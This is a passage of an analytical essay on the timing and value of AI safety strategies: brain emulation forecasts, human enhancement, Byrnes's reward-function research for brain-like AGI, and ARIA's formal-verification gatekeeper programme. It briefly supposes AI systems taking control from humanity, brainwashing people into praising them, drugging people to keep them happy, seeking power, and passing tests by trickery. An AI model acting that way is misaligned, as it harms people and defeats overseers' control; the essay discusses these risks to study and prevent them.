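Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, combined separate guesses about computing, scanning and neuroscience. For each of 100,000 simulated futures, the model randomly drew the level of detail an emulation would need, a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for the price of computing. Serious work on scanning began within 30 years and usually took about a decade, while the time for neuroscience varied much more. Emulation arrived once all three were ready. In the futures where it arrived, the median date was 2064, and the middle half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4 per cent came before 2040.

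Sandberg warns that the inputs are largely his own guesses. Computing was the last of the three to be ready in 56 per cent of the successful futures, and in a fifth of all futures computers never became powerful enough. Using a different set of historical hardware data moved the median only to 2059, but it raised the share of futures without sufficient hardware to 51 per cent. Schons now thinks that a lack of biological data holds the field back more than computing speed does. If that is right, much of the delay in the 2014 model comes from computing when it should come from biological data.

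Zanichelli and colleagues report that, by 2025, the amount of neural activity researchers could record at once had grown about a hundredfold since 2008, and adult fruit flies had complete wiring diagrams. The largest piece of human brain mapped in the same detail is about one cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Recording every neuron in a living mammal will probably remain extremely difficult, so Zanichelli and colleagues propose using small animals to learn how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, and applying the results to larger brains. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away.

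Schons's date of the late 2040s is deliberately optimistic. Schons assumes that researchers first emulate an animal with fewer than a million neurons, which Schons thinks could take three to eight years and about $100 million. A mouse would follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human emulation would cost tens of billions. Schons says the costs could easily be ten times higher.

In 2026 the field had not finished the first of these steps. According to Binder, the most advanced whole-animal model was still of the worm *C. elegans*. It reproduced basic movements, but its synapses were fixed, so it could not learn. Another team had recorded 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and hoped to complete the same fish's wiring diagram that year.

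Ord's forecast gives about a 42 per cent chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by 2048, which is roughly Schons's date for emulation. The chance falls to 29 per cent if emulation comes 20 years later than that, and to 17 per cent if it comes 50 years later. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast gives only about 12 per cent for 2048. Averaged over all of Sandberg's dates, the chance that emulation arrives before transformative AI is about 30 per cent on Ord's forecast and no more than about 11 per cent on Kokotajlo's. These figures assume that emulation is possible and that somebody pays for it. They cover the first emulation of any kind, not copies of particular people.

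### Building emulations after AGI

Binder expects AGI to come first, probably within 5 to 10 years, and estimates how quickly AI could then complete whole-brain emulation. AI could trace neurons through brain images at almost no cost and choose better experiments, but some physical steps would still take months.

| Step after AGI | Time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the learning rules | 3–12 months | Each batch of neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
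| Test the method on a mouse | 2–4 months | Each correction takes weeks or months |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing the tissue takes at least several weeks |

Most of the steps have to be done in order. Binder's very optimistic estimate is about six months in total, with around $10 billion spent on equipment, but the work could easily take more than twelve months. A cautious team might also test the method on monkeys first. In the model that Lifland and colleagues cite, superintelligence arrives about a year after human-level AI research, so emulation might well miss that deadline too.

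Emulations would also be expensive to run. Binder estimates that each would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, mainly because storing the state of so many synapses takes a lot of memory. Running one would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. With 20,000 chips and the highest speed Binder thinks likely, about five times human speed, an hour's worth of human thought would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. One per cent of the AI chips expected to exist at the end of 2027 could run about 50 emulations. Binder made these rough estimates with help from Claude, but Schons also gives a figure of about 20,000 chips for a human brain, even with the simplest possible model of each neuron.

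This is a serious problem for the plan to run thousands of trusted people, because 50 extra researchers would be far outnumbered by the AI systems that could run on the same chips. The problem is less serious if the aim is to study one or two copies as working examples of human values. Binder doubts that this would help much either, because researchers can already interview living people and run experiments with them, and language models have learned much about human values from human writing.

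### The value of a $100 million investment

Binder thinks emulations might matter much only if a global moratorium stopped further AI development for long enough to build and use them. Money spent before AGI would then help if it made emulations ready just before the moratorium collapsed instead of just after.

Binder estimates that $100 million would shorten the work after AGI by only 0.3 months, because AI would soon overtake most of what researchers can discover now, and working out the learning rules probably requires something close to AGI. If the work after AGI takes 12 months, the chance of finishing before the moratorium collapses rises by at most Δ/(eT), or 0.9 percentage points. The gain reaches that maximum only if the moratorium lasts 12 months on average, so Binder uses 0.3 points.

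Binder then assumes a 10 per cent chance that emulations are useful in principle and, if so, a 10 per cent chance that the world can sustain a moratorium. In that case, having emulations ready in time reduces existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, by 10 percentage points. The expected reduction in risk is

0.3% × 10% × 10% × 10 points = 0.0003 percentage points

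This equals 0.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per billion dollars. The result is proportional to each of the two 10 per cent assumptions.

| Emulations are useful | A moratorium is possible | Basis points per $1 billion | Same, with the maximum 0.9-point timing gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 30% | 2.7 | 8.3 |
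| 50% | 50% | 7.5 | 23 |

Binder thinks that investing $10 million, at 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, might be worthwhile, but that $1 billion, at 0.05 basis points per billion, would be far too much. For $100 million to do as well per dollar as $10 million, the two probabilities would have to multiply to 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, for example 50 per cent and 10 per cent. Informed people could easily disagree by that much, so the case against $100 million is fairly weak. For $1 billion, the probabilities would have to multiply to 30 per cent, or about 55 per cent each, which is much harder to defend. No government has yet attempted anything like a moratorium of a year or more.

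The calculation also leaves out the benefit of emulations that arrive before AGI. This omission matters more to someone with broad timelines. On Ord's forecast, finishing in 2047 instead of 2048 would raise the chance of being in time by about 0.8 percentage points. If the whole programme costs $30 billion and progress is proportional to spending, an extra $100 million would bring completion forward by a little under a month. If Binder's figures for usefulness and risk reduction still apply, this gives about 0.6 basis points per billion dollars, twice the result for the moratorium. This assumes that someone else provides the other $30 billion. If the chance of that is only one in five, the figure drops to about 0.1.

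### More money and earlier benefits

Much larger funding could shorten the schedule, and the cost of mapping brains has already fallen quickly. Schons recalls that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, expected a mouse wiring diagram to take up to 17 years and require $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading. Schons now sees a way to do it in about five years for around $100 million. Expansion microscopy accounts for part of the change. Researchers can also tag each neuron with its own combination of coloured proteins, and a Google tool called PATHFINDER reduces human proofreading about 80-fold.

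Binder agrees that spending hundreds of billions of dollars, as the AI industry does, would bring emulation meaningfully closer. But no one seems likely to spend that much before AGI, and the field is so small that it would need years to hire and train people and build laboratories. If AGI is less than five years away, Binder expects extra money to have basically no useful effect.

Money also speeds up brain scanning more than recording from living brains. Twice as many microscopes can scan a brain in about half the time. Researchers can record about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, which gives 20 million readings a second, but recording every neuron in a human brain at the rate Schons uses would take 17 trillion readings a second. Buying more electrodes or microscopes does not solve this problem, because electrodes damage the tissue they pass through and microscopes cannot image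 far into it.

Some of the benefits might come long before a complete emulation. According to a comment on *Digital people could make AI safer*, the same neuroscience could lead to high-bandwidth brain–computer interfaces, which might also help with alignment. In a debate with Benson-Tilsen under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Steven Byrnes says that a whole-brain wiring diagram would help researchers decide which groups of neurons to study first in the part of the brain behind innate drives. He says this part contains a few thousand distinct groups and that researchers carefully characterise about ten a year, a rate at which they would need centuries to cover them all.

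Binder also thinks that alignment researchers may learn something from neuroscience about how values form. They would not need a finished emulation to learn it. This favours funding the most useful pieces separately, because a wiring diagram ready in 2035 is much more likely to arrive in time than an emulation ready in 2048.

### Whether partial emulation would bring dangerous AI closer

Benson-Tilsen objects that emulation research would do harm unless it succeeded completely. Long before a project emulated a whole brain, it would produce accurate models of single neurons, or of how the cortex learns, which AI developers could use to build more capable systems. A powerful AI might need only some of the brain's methods, whereas human values probably depend on many more of them. Benson-Tilsen therefore thinks that solving anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the problem would be quite bad, and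 doubts that such a large project could keep its results secret.

Machine learning could make this worse. A team that did not understand some part of the brain might train a neural network to do that part's job. It is easier to train a network to be useful than to be human, so each replacement could make the emulation more capable and less like a person. Some companies are already looking to the brain for ideas. Benson-Tilsen points to Flourish, which has $500 million in funding and employs a neuroscientist who hopes to discover the brain's core algorithm.

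Binder estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by only about a day, largely because neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI. Benson-Tilsen thinks it has contributed little because neuroscience has not progressed very far, and that a project close to success would contribute more. Binder's estimate does not fully answer the objection, because a typical grant could have a tiny effect even if a nearly complete emulation would be dangerous.

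Byrnes agrees with the objection to projects that aim at complete human emulation, but supports mapping the brain's wiring. Many smaller studies have already examined the circuits that repeat throughout the cortex, so a whole-brain map is unlikely to reveal much more about how those circuits learn. It could reveal a lot about the innate drives, which consist of many different circuits. Byrnes admits that even the best mapping project might speed up AI a little, but thinks researchers would learn enough about alignment to justify the risk. Benson-Tilsen replies that people have justified similar tradeoffs before, with bad results, and that funders have been poor at telling which projects would do harm.

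A partial emulation can do harm by hastening transformative AI only if it is finished before that AI arrives. On Ord's forecast, the chance that transformative AI has not arrived is 50 per cent in 2038 and 42 per cent in 2048. So if a partial emulation in 2038 came early enough to do harm, a complete one in 2048 would probably still be in time, unless the partial one had sped up AI's arrival. Short timelines therefore weaken both the case for emulation and the objection to it. The balance depends more on whether a project that gets halfway is likely to finish. That looks doubtful while the learning rules remain unknown, which makes wiring diagrams a safer investment than a full emulation programme.

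### Human intelligence enhancement

Another approach is to make people more intelligent so that they can solve alignment themselves. This would not require copying a brain, and the researchers would have ordinary human minds and values. Embryo-based methods, such as selecting or editing embryos for genes associated with intelligence, have an unavoidable delay of roughly twenty years while the children grow up and learn enough to do research.

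If a method were ready at the end of 2031, the first enhanced researchers would start work around the end of 2051. The chance that transformative AI has not arrived by then is about 39 per cent on Ord's forecast and 10 per cent on Kokotajlo's. The researchers would also need time to solve the problem. If that takes the ten stages of research assumed in *The benefit of intervening sooner*, the chance that they finish before transformative AI arrives falls to about 28 per cent on Ord's forecast.

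A method that worked on adults would remove the twenty-year wait. With the same start date and research time, it would have about a 40 per cent chance of arriving in time. The gain is larger if AI is likely to come sooner. At the essay's 5 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe, removing the wait raises the chance of arriving in time from about 10 to 29 per cent. People who already understand alignment could also be enhanced, and researchers would learn much sooner whether the method worked. An adult method could take almost twenty years longer to develop than an embryo-based one and still produce enhanced researchers first.

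Nobody yet knows how to make adults much more intelligent. Brain–computer interfaces are one possibility. Benson-Tilsen would accept some risk of exposing the brain's algorithms to AI developers if an interface could raise intelligence, but does not see how an interface would do that.

Benson-Tilsen still favours work on human enhancement, partly out of pessimism about the alternatives. In the debate with Byrnes, Benson-Tilsen doubts that today's researchers have any real chance of solving alignment, and would rather delay AGI. Treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay it significantly, though not forever. A plan that takes decades makes more sense alongside an effort to delay AGI that long. Starting sooner can also be valuable even when the plan will probably be too late, as in the example from *The benefit of intervening sooner*.

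Byrnes thinks a worldwide halt to basic AI research is extremely unlikely, so people also have to prepare for worlds in which enhancement comes too late or doesn't work. Byrnes considers those worlds at least as likely as the ones where it succeeds, and not much more hopeless. Enhanced people might be better at building AI as well as at making it safe, which could leave the situation much the same. Enhancement therefore reduces the risk only if enough of these people choose to work on safety, and with embryo-based methods nobody would know what they chose for about twenty years.

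## Safety research for brain-like AGI

Byrnes's research prepares for AI built on the human brain's learning algorithm. If another kind of AI determines humanity's future first, the work will have been unnecessary, even if it was ready early. An evaluator therefore has to allow for the risk that the research is irrelevant as well as the risk that it is late.

### The blank in the source code

Byrnes thinks human intelligence comes mainly from one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He classes it as a form of model-based reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. A model-based version also learns how the world works, so it can predict a plan's results before acting on it. In people, the rewards come from innate drives, such as hunger, which makes food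 pleasant. According to *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, these drives depend on evolved circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex learns largely from scratch.

In an artificial version, programmers would write the reward function themselves and could put anything in it. Byrnes expects them to start as reinforcement-learning researchers always have, by trying an obvious reward function and seeing if the system does something impressive. If the system misbehaves, they would switch it off and try another reward function. As the system becomes more capable, this method eventually stops working, and a mistake could be catastrophic. Developers who notice the danger in time would need the designs that Byrnes's programme is meant to supply.

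### Two plans for filling it

One of the two plans in *My AGI safety research* is to shape the system's desires directly, so that it wants to obey people, follow the law or invent a better solar cell. Byrnes's main worry is that the system would keep learning. A desire that programmers attach to one of its concepts today may lead to different behavior once it has new ideas and options. Its motives would also be unlike those of any creature that has existed, so no one would have experience to draw on.

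The other plan is to base the reward function on human social instincts. Some people turn out wise and kind, which suggests that innate drives can produce good motives. But those people think at human speed and live among others of roughly equal power. Byrnes fears the same instincts would not keep a much faster and more powerful system kind. At the end of 2025 he thought both plans had severe problems, and he had no better idea.

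By July 2026 Byrnes had become much more pessimistic about shaping desires directly and had worked out the second plan in more detail. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) focuses on two instincts. "Sympathy reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy, and "approval reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend thinks well of you. A powerful AI with only sympathy reward might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips to keep them happy. Approval reward could restrain it, because people who want approval often come to take pride in being honest and helpful, even when nobody is watching. But an AI that simply wanted praise might brainwash people into praising it.

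Byrnes tentatively proposes making the AI dislike being confused, in the hope that it will come to take pride in finding the truth and sharing it. He calls this a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", and would have it help work out what to do next. He does not yet know how strong each reward should be, or whether the motives would survive a huge imbalance of power. These doubts belong in the estimate of technical success, because they would remain even if the deadline were a century away.

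### Irrelevance and lateness

This work has to be finished by the time brain-like AGI is invented, or very soon afterwards. Byrnes assumes that other groups will build it within two years of the first, and quite possibly within months, so the first group could not wait long for the research to finish.

Safety research for brain-like AGI stays relevant until other kinds of AI settle the outcome, for example by taking control from humanity or by being safe and capable enough to solve the reward-function problem themselves. Until then, even if other kinds of AI have transformed the economy, somebody may still build brain-like AGI and have to choose its reward function.

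The on-time probability is therefore a product:

P(relevant) × P(ready before brain-like AGI, if relevant)

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40 per cent chance that an AI other than a language model determines the outcome, and a 50 per cent chance that such an AI would be brain-like. The research would then have a 20 per cent chance of being relevant.

The second factor needs a forecast for brain-like AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes says the new kind of AI will probably take 5 to 25 years, while stressing that nobody knows and that it could come sooner or later than that. He thinks 25 years is a reasonable upper figure because neuroscience has worked on the problem for decades without success. He won't rule out five because the whole of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, was a backwater as recently as 2012. Counting from the essay's publication in June 2025, the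 range runs from mid-2030 to mid-2050. One simple reading spreads 80 per cent of the probability evenly over those twenty years and puts 10 per cent on either side. If the safety research, including its adoption, would be complete by mid-2040, it has a 50 per cent chance of being ready first. The on-time probability is then

0.20 × 0.50 = 10%

The chance that the research will be irrelevant lowers the estimate more than the chance that it will be late. Finishing five years earlier would raise the probability of being ready in time to 70 per cent and the product to 14 per cent. Even if the research were ready tomorrow, the product could not exceed 20 per cent, the probability that the research is relevant.

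General forecasts of transformative AI would give the wrong second factor, because they include futures in which language models get there first, which the first factor already excludes. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, for example, there is about a 19 per cent chance that AI as good as top experts will not have arrived by mid-2040. Using that figure would count the success of language models twice and cut the product from 10 to 4 per cent.

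Research with a 10 per cent chance of being on time may still be attractive if few people are working on the problem. Byrnes estimates that more than 95 per cent of people in AI alignment, safety and governance expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence. This neglect may make an extra researcher more valuable, though it doesn't make the research more likely to be on time.

### A very short final step

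Byrnes thinks the safety research must be finished before brain-like AI looks important. He guesses that once such AI does something impressive that language models cannot, superintelligence will be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. *AI 2027* put the same gap at millions of person-years. A team of 100 could do 30 person-years of work in under four months if they could divide it up. Byrnes thinks getting to superintelligence could take up to two years, or could happen within a single training run.

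Byrnes's argument rests on how the two kinds of AI learn. A language model learns to do a lot by imitating human writing, so it becomes useful long before it can do everything people can. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, and very little more to get it far beyond that. He thinks any obstacle that could keep a brain-like system from superintelligence would already have kept it from being impressive. Researchers who got stuck on the details could consult some 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works.

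If Byrnes is right, safety researchers who wait for a clear warning will have at most two years for a problem he has already spent years on. The new AI could not do much of the work for them. Byrnes expects that by the time it could contribute to alignment research, it could invent superintelligence much more easily. This kind of AI would therefore leave almost no time between useful automation and the deadline, a gap that could otherwise let twenty years of research fit into a few. Language models could help earlier, though Byrnes expects them to remain tools, more like a search engine than a colleague.

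Current proposals to slow AI down would hardly delay this deadline either. Byrnes guesses that one consumer graphics card could train a brain-like AGI, which would put it within reach of tens of thousands of groups. The research leading to brain-like AGI consists of small, openly published experiments, which a waiting period for new frontier language models would not affect.

Several commenters on the essay think the final step would take much longer. One argues that the first brain-like systems would be inefficient, and that developers would combine them with language models and run them on huge clusters. Such a system could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone trained a superintelligence on a graphics card. The same commenter estimates that a Go program needs 30 to 300 times more computing to improve from skilled human to strongly superhuman play. If one graphics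 card is enough to reach human level, a similar increase would require at most 300 cards, which would not be hard to obtain.

Another objection is that the brain may depend on about 20 separate innovations. Evolution works by small improvements, so each innovation was probably useful by itself, and researchers who had found only some of them might have an AGI that was very expensive or no better than an unskilled worker. Byrnes replies that a system with parts missing would not outdo language models, so few people would notice it until the work was nearly complete. A third commenter supports him with a comparison to steam engines. Inventors developed them from cruder engines that worked, but someone copying a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

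The figure of 0 to 30 person-years is, as Byrnes says, a guess. It depends on his belief that intelligence has a fairly simple core, and the human brain is some evidence for this but not proof. If the final step took three years and safety researchers could use all that time, the second factor in the example would rise from 50 to 62 per cent. Researchers would also finally have real systems to experiment on, which might help more than the extra time.

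### Whether language models will stop short

The 40 per cent in the example is the figure people would dispute most, and Byrnes would put it much higher. In June 2026 he regretted having predicted a "plateau", since chess programs also keep improving but will never take over the world. He now says language models may keep improving at some things while always remaining bad at others that matter.

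In the discussion under *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes describes a kind of "figuring things out", especially over long periods, that people can do and language models never will. He is confident that language models could not wipe out humanity and then develop technology centuries ahead of ours, but less confident that they could not wipe out humanity and then perish. The second scenario would also end humanity, so the relevance of his research is uncertain even on his own view.

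The essay argues that language models still owe most of their ability to imitation. Developers now also train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but this conveys far less information per hour of computing than imitation does. Even if it took up half of all training, it might supply only 0.01 per cent of what the model learns. One commenter replies that some information matters far more than the rest. A model's general method of reasoning may take up very little space compared with the facts it has learned, and reinforcement learning could change that method. Byrnes agrees that this training contributes a lot, so the 0.01 per cent figure is a poor guide to how much it can achieve.

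*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) gives a more specific reason to expect a lasting limit. Byrnes argues that a system cannot acquire the ability to keep learning just by imitating people who have it. But he accepts that developers might add a separate process that keeps retraining the model on new data, and leaves open whether this would work. The argument therefore counts more against pure imitation than against what language models may become.

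The results of 2026 have made Byrnes's position harder to defend. Over the summer, he argued that mathematicians could use ideas they already had to quickly understand new proofs by language models, citing a result on the unit distance conjecture. AlphaZero, by contrast, went beyond centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72-hour training runs.

The Riemann hypothesis is a more awkward case. In 2025 Byrnes used it to explain how an important idea could stay hidden for decades despite a large reward for finding it, as the brain's algorithm might. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, though it made progress on a related problem. Claude proved the hypothesis that November, in the machine-checked proof that Novaknown described. Whatever language models lack did not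 stop Claude from solving the problem Byrnes had chosen as an example of a hidden insight.

Unlike proofs, however, many long projects cannot be checked automatically. Byrnes's own example of something far beyond AI in 2025 was founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by an analyst at the AI safety group Redwood Research, raised the estimated probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 to just under 30 per cent, but the striking gains were on software tasks whose results, like proofs, are easy to check.

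If language models do automate AI research, they may invent brain-like AGI themselves. Byrnes expects people to do most of that work, but says that who does it makes little difference to the alignment problem. It could greatly affect the discount, because the research would remain relevant but the deadline might come years earlier. Success for language models can therefore reduce either the chance that the research is relevant or the chance that it finishes in time. If an evaluator responds to the 2026 results by lowering the chance that language models stop short from 40 to 20 per cent, the on-time probability falls from 10 to 5 per cent, even with the same deadline.

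### What happens if they stall

One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* responds with "a big sigh of relief" to the idea that language models will stall, because their success is the only reason many people expect AGI soon. If they do stall, the commenter sees no compelling reason to expect a much better approach in the next 5 or 10 years, since neuroscience is an old field and researchers still have not found the brain's core algorithm.

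A second commenter answers that computing has become cheap. In 2025 it cost about $200,000 to do a training run with roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, and the commenter expected this to fall to about $30,000 within five years. Many more groups could then afford to experiment at that scale. Leaving aside any help from language models, the commenter thinks such reasons justify at most about a 25 per cent chance of AGI within ten years.

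In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander estimates the wait from the age of the last breakthrough. His rule of thumb, Lindy's Law, says that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last breakthrough was A years ago, the chance that the next one is still more than t years away is

A / (A + t)

The design behind today's language models dates from 2017, nine years before Alexander wrote. The rule gives a 25 per cent chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50 per cent chance within nine. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives a 25 per cent chance within about five years and a 50 per cent chance within about sixteen. He expects the real wait to be shorter, because there are far more researchers now and AI will help them. The rule is crude,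 but it does not depend on any theory of the brain.

The table applies these views to the example, keeping the 20 per cent chance of relevance and the completion date of mid-2040. It treats each forecast as the date of brain-like AGI, although a new approach might need some years of development first. The cheap-computing row assumes a constant hazard.

| If language models stall | Chance that the research is ready first | On-time probability |
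|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 5 to 25 years | 50% | 10% |
| Alexander's rule, an advance as big as language models | 39% | 8% |
| Alexander's rule, an advance as big as deep learning | 53% | 11% |
| Cheap computing, 25% within ten years | 65% | 13% |

If the rival is far off, the research is less likely to arrive too late, and the commenter's relief is justified to that extent. But the research may also be less likely to be relevant, because during a long wait somebody could develop a third kind of AI, or governments could agree on controls strong enough to stop brain-like AGI from being built carelessly. If the longer wait reduced the chance that brain-like AGI comes next from 50 to 35 per cent, the on-time probability would be at most 14 per cent, even if the research were certain to be ready.

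## Formal guarantees and mathematical theory

Safety research for brain-like AGI is useful only if somebody builds that kind of AI. Research on formal guarantees runs less risk of targeting the wrong kind of AI, because the guarantees don't depend on how developers built the system. Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a system whose inner workings nobody understands, as long as a verifier can show that its actions will be safe. The bigger risks are that the mathematics takes too long and that developers never adopt it. ARIA's programme on formal guarantees, Safeguarded AI, has already had to change its plans because AI improved faster than expected.

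### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis, the programme's founding document, proposed a "gatekeeper" that would stand between a powerful AI and the system it controls, such as an electricity grid. Other AI models would do much of the work of building the gatekeeper. They would help engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and specify what must not happen, then search for a proof that the AI controller meets the specification. A small, separately verified program would check the proof. Further training would produce a controller that performs well and is easy to verify. If verification failed during operation, a backup controller would take over, which would perform less well but be provably safe in a wider range of situations.

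The proof would usually set a limit on a probability, such as the chance that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

The world model, the specification, and the verifier can each be more or less rigorous. At the weak end, the world model is a black-box simulator, human judges decide what counts as safe, and the verifier is a set of tests. At the strong end, the world model is a provably sound simplification of physics, the specification covers everything people want, and the proof is short enough for a person to read. Engineers already write specifications for aircraft controllers and robots, so research is needed mainly for AI that acts in open-ended settings among people.

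A proof is only as reliable as the world model behind it. If the model has a chance ε of being wrong at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the chance of error is 0.1 per cent per day, the chance of no error is 97 per cent over a month but only 69 per cent over a year. One suggestion is therefore to approve an AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, also favours continuous monitoring and updating for AI security, citing a proof that extends Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI.

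### The original schedule

The programme's first task was to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow field. Dalrymple hoped this would convince scientists around the world that AI with guarantees was feasible, and that such AI could defend humanity well enough against rogue AI within 15 years. Countries and companies could then agree to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers until that defence was ready.

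A simple game-theory model in the thesis shows why the schedule mattered. Two players each choose between guaranteed-safe AI and mainstream AI. If the safe route needs more than about 25 years of research, neither player wants an agreement. If it needs 14 to 25 years, both would gain from an agreement, but each has an incentive to break it. If it needs less than about 14 years, it is rational for each to keep the agreement if the other does. The result also depends on what share of unconstrained AI's profit the safe route would earn in the meantime.

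Dalrymple assumed that people in 2024 expected the research to take 30 years and the safe route to earn 3 per cent of that profit. He also assumed that a successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent, and that the true figures would be 10 years and 20 per cent. In the table, these periods and the 15-year limit start from the thesis's publication in February 2024. The table's percentages are the chance that transformative AI (for Ord) or AI as good as top experts (for Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast) will not have arrived by the end of each period.

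| Years of research | Ready in early | Ord | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2034 | 66% | 33% |
| 13 | 2037 | 55% | 24% |
| 15 | 2039 | 49% | 21% |
| 30 | 2054 | 38% | under 10% |

The agreement would have delayed the deadline, so these figures describe the plan's chances without an agreement. They also assume that the research keeps to schedule. With overruns like those in the software sample, a ten-year plan has a median duration of about 16 years, longer than the 14-year limit. Players who allowed for ordinary delays would therefore have had a reason to break the agreement from the start.

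### How ARIA changed course

ARIA gave the programme a budget of £59 million, and work began in mid-2024. One part would build tools for writing models and checking proofs, another would adapt AI models to use those tools, and a third would apply the results. ARIA planned to give £18 million for the machine-learning part to a single non-profit organisation with strong security and governance. ARIA first funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals.

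By November 2025, ARIA had cancelled the award. In an interview with ARIA, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected. Many of the abilities the award was meant to fund now seemed likely to arrive soon without it. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told colleagues that the programme would probably choose none of the teams. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection at once, and the chief executive agreed.

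ARIA then changed the applications part as well, dropping a planned second round of funding for physical systems such as power grids. ARIA had intended the round to show that companies could release AI through a gatekeeper instead of a general-purpose chatbot. It said it dropped the round because AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper on one company's product gives little protection if an attacker can get a similar model elsewhere.

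Nora Ammann took over from Dalrymple in spring 2026. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), directors usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, so that they feel pressure to cut projects that aren't working. A plan lasting 10 to 15 years would therefore have needed support from several successive directors.

In May 2026, Ammann published a new thesis that moved the £18 million to the tools, made cybersecurity the first application and kept the end date of late 2027. Because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. By December, ARIA was accepting proposals on a rolling basis from teams that would work in eight-week cycles to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team would attack each finished system.

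### What the change gained and gave up

The £18 million effort might have finished well before transformative AI and still made little difference, because general models would soon have had the same abilities. Suppose it had produced those abilities a year before the general models did. At an annual hazard rate of 10 per cent, transformative AI has at most a 10 per cent chance of arriving within that year, and otherwise the general models would have been in time too. An evaluator should account for this redundancy separately from lateness.

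Results from 2026 support Dalrymple's expectation for proofs. General models now write them in bulk, as Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. But the cancelled effort also included building world models, reasoning consistently about them, and training controllers that are easy to verify. Success with proofs is much weaker evidence that general models will soon do those things well.

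The abilities have also arrived in a less safe form than the one Dalrymple and colleagues suggested in 2024. They suggested training a specialised AI only on mathematics and computer science, so that it would know little about the outside world and have few chances to seek power. The general models that now write proofs know a great deal about the world. The checker would catch a false proof from such a model, but not a subtly bad specification that the model had helped to write. Ammann lists as an open question whether the programme can assume that leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

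The tools became more valuable because capable AI can make much more use of them. Ammann wants to replace proof software designed for people with a system in which many agents can work on the same models and proofs at once. Dalrymple also expects AI companies to train their models with the tools. A proof has to cover every case, so as a training signal it is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, which a program can pass by luck or trickery. Models trained this way would be better at using the tools.

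ARIA gave up the goal of an international agreement, which accounted for most of the original plan's potential benefit. Verified software can protect a water system from hackers or a rogue AI, but it doesn't stop anyone from building a misaligned AI. In return, the new plan is much more likely to finish in time. On Ord's forecast, there is about a 94 per cent chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the end of 2027. Even on the much shorter timelines of Lifland and colleagues, the odds are roughly even.

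A better chance of being on time isn't enough to justify a change of goal, because the new goal may do much less good. If, for illustration, the original plan had a 5 per cent chance of being ready and adopted in time and the new one has a 60 per cent chance, the new plan is better only if its success would do more than a twelfth as much good.

### Writing the specification

Even when proofs are cheap, someone still has to decide what to prove. In *Specifications Don't Exist* (Galois, 2025), Mike Dodds distinguishes difficult tasks from merely expensive ones. Proofs about software used to be very expensive, but writing an adequate specification for a general-purpose AI is still difficult.

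Suppose developers want to guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on almost anything about the person who follows it. The developers could instead require that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. In either case, people disagree about what counts as harm.

An approximate definition of harm may not be enough. A measurable stand-in for harm can work well in ordinary situations but fail once an AI starts optimising for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. More capable AIs need more accurate specifications, so one that works for today's systems might fail for the more capable ones, where accuracy matters most.

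Some specifications are easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. Engineers can state that a self-driving car must not hit anyone, even if they haven't defined what it means for its camera software to recognise a pedestrian correctly. AI can also help by finding cases where two proposed specifications give different answers, so people can decide which one they meant. But Ammann wants the people a system affects to have a say in which risks are acceptable, and AI can't speed up that deliberation nearly as much as it speeds up proofs.

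### Sceptics and their critics

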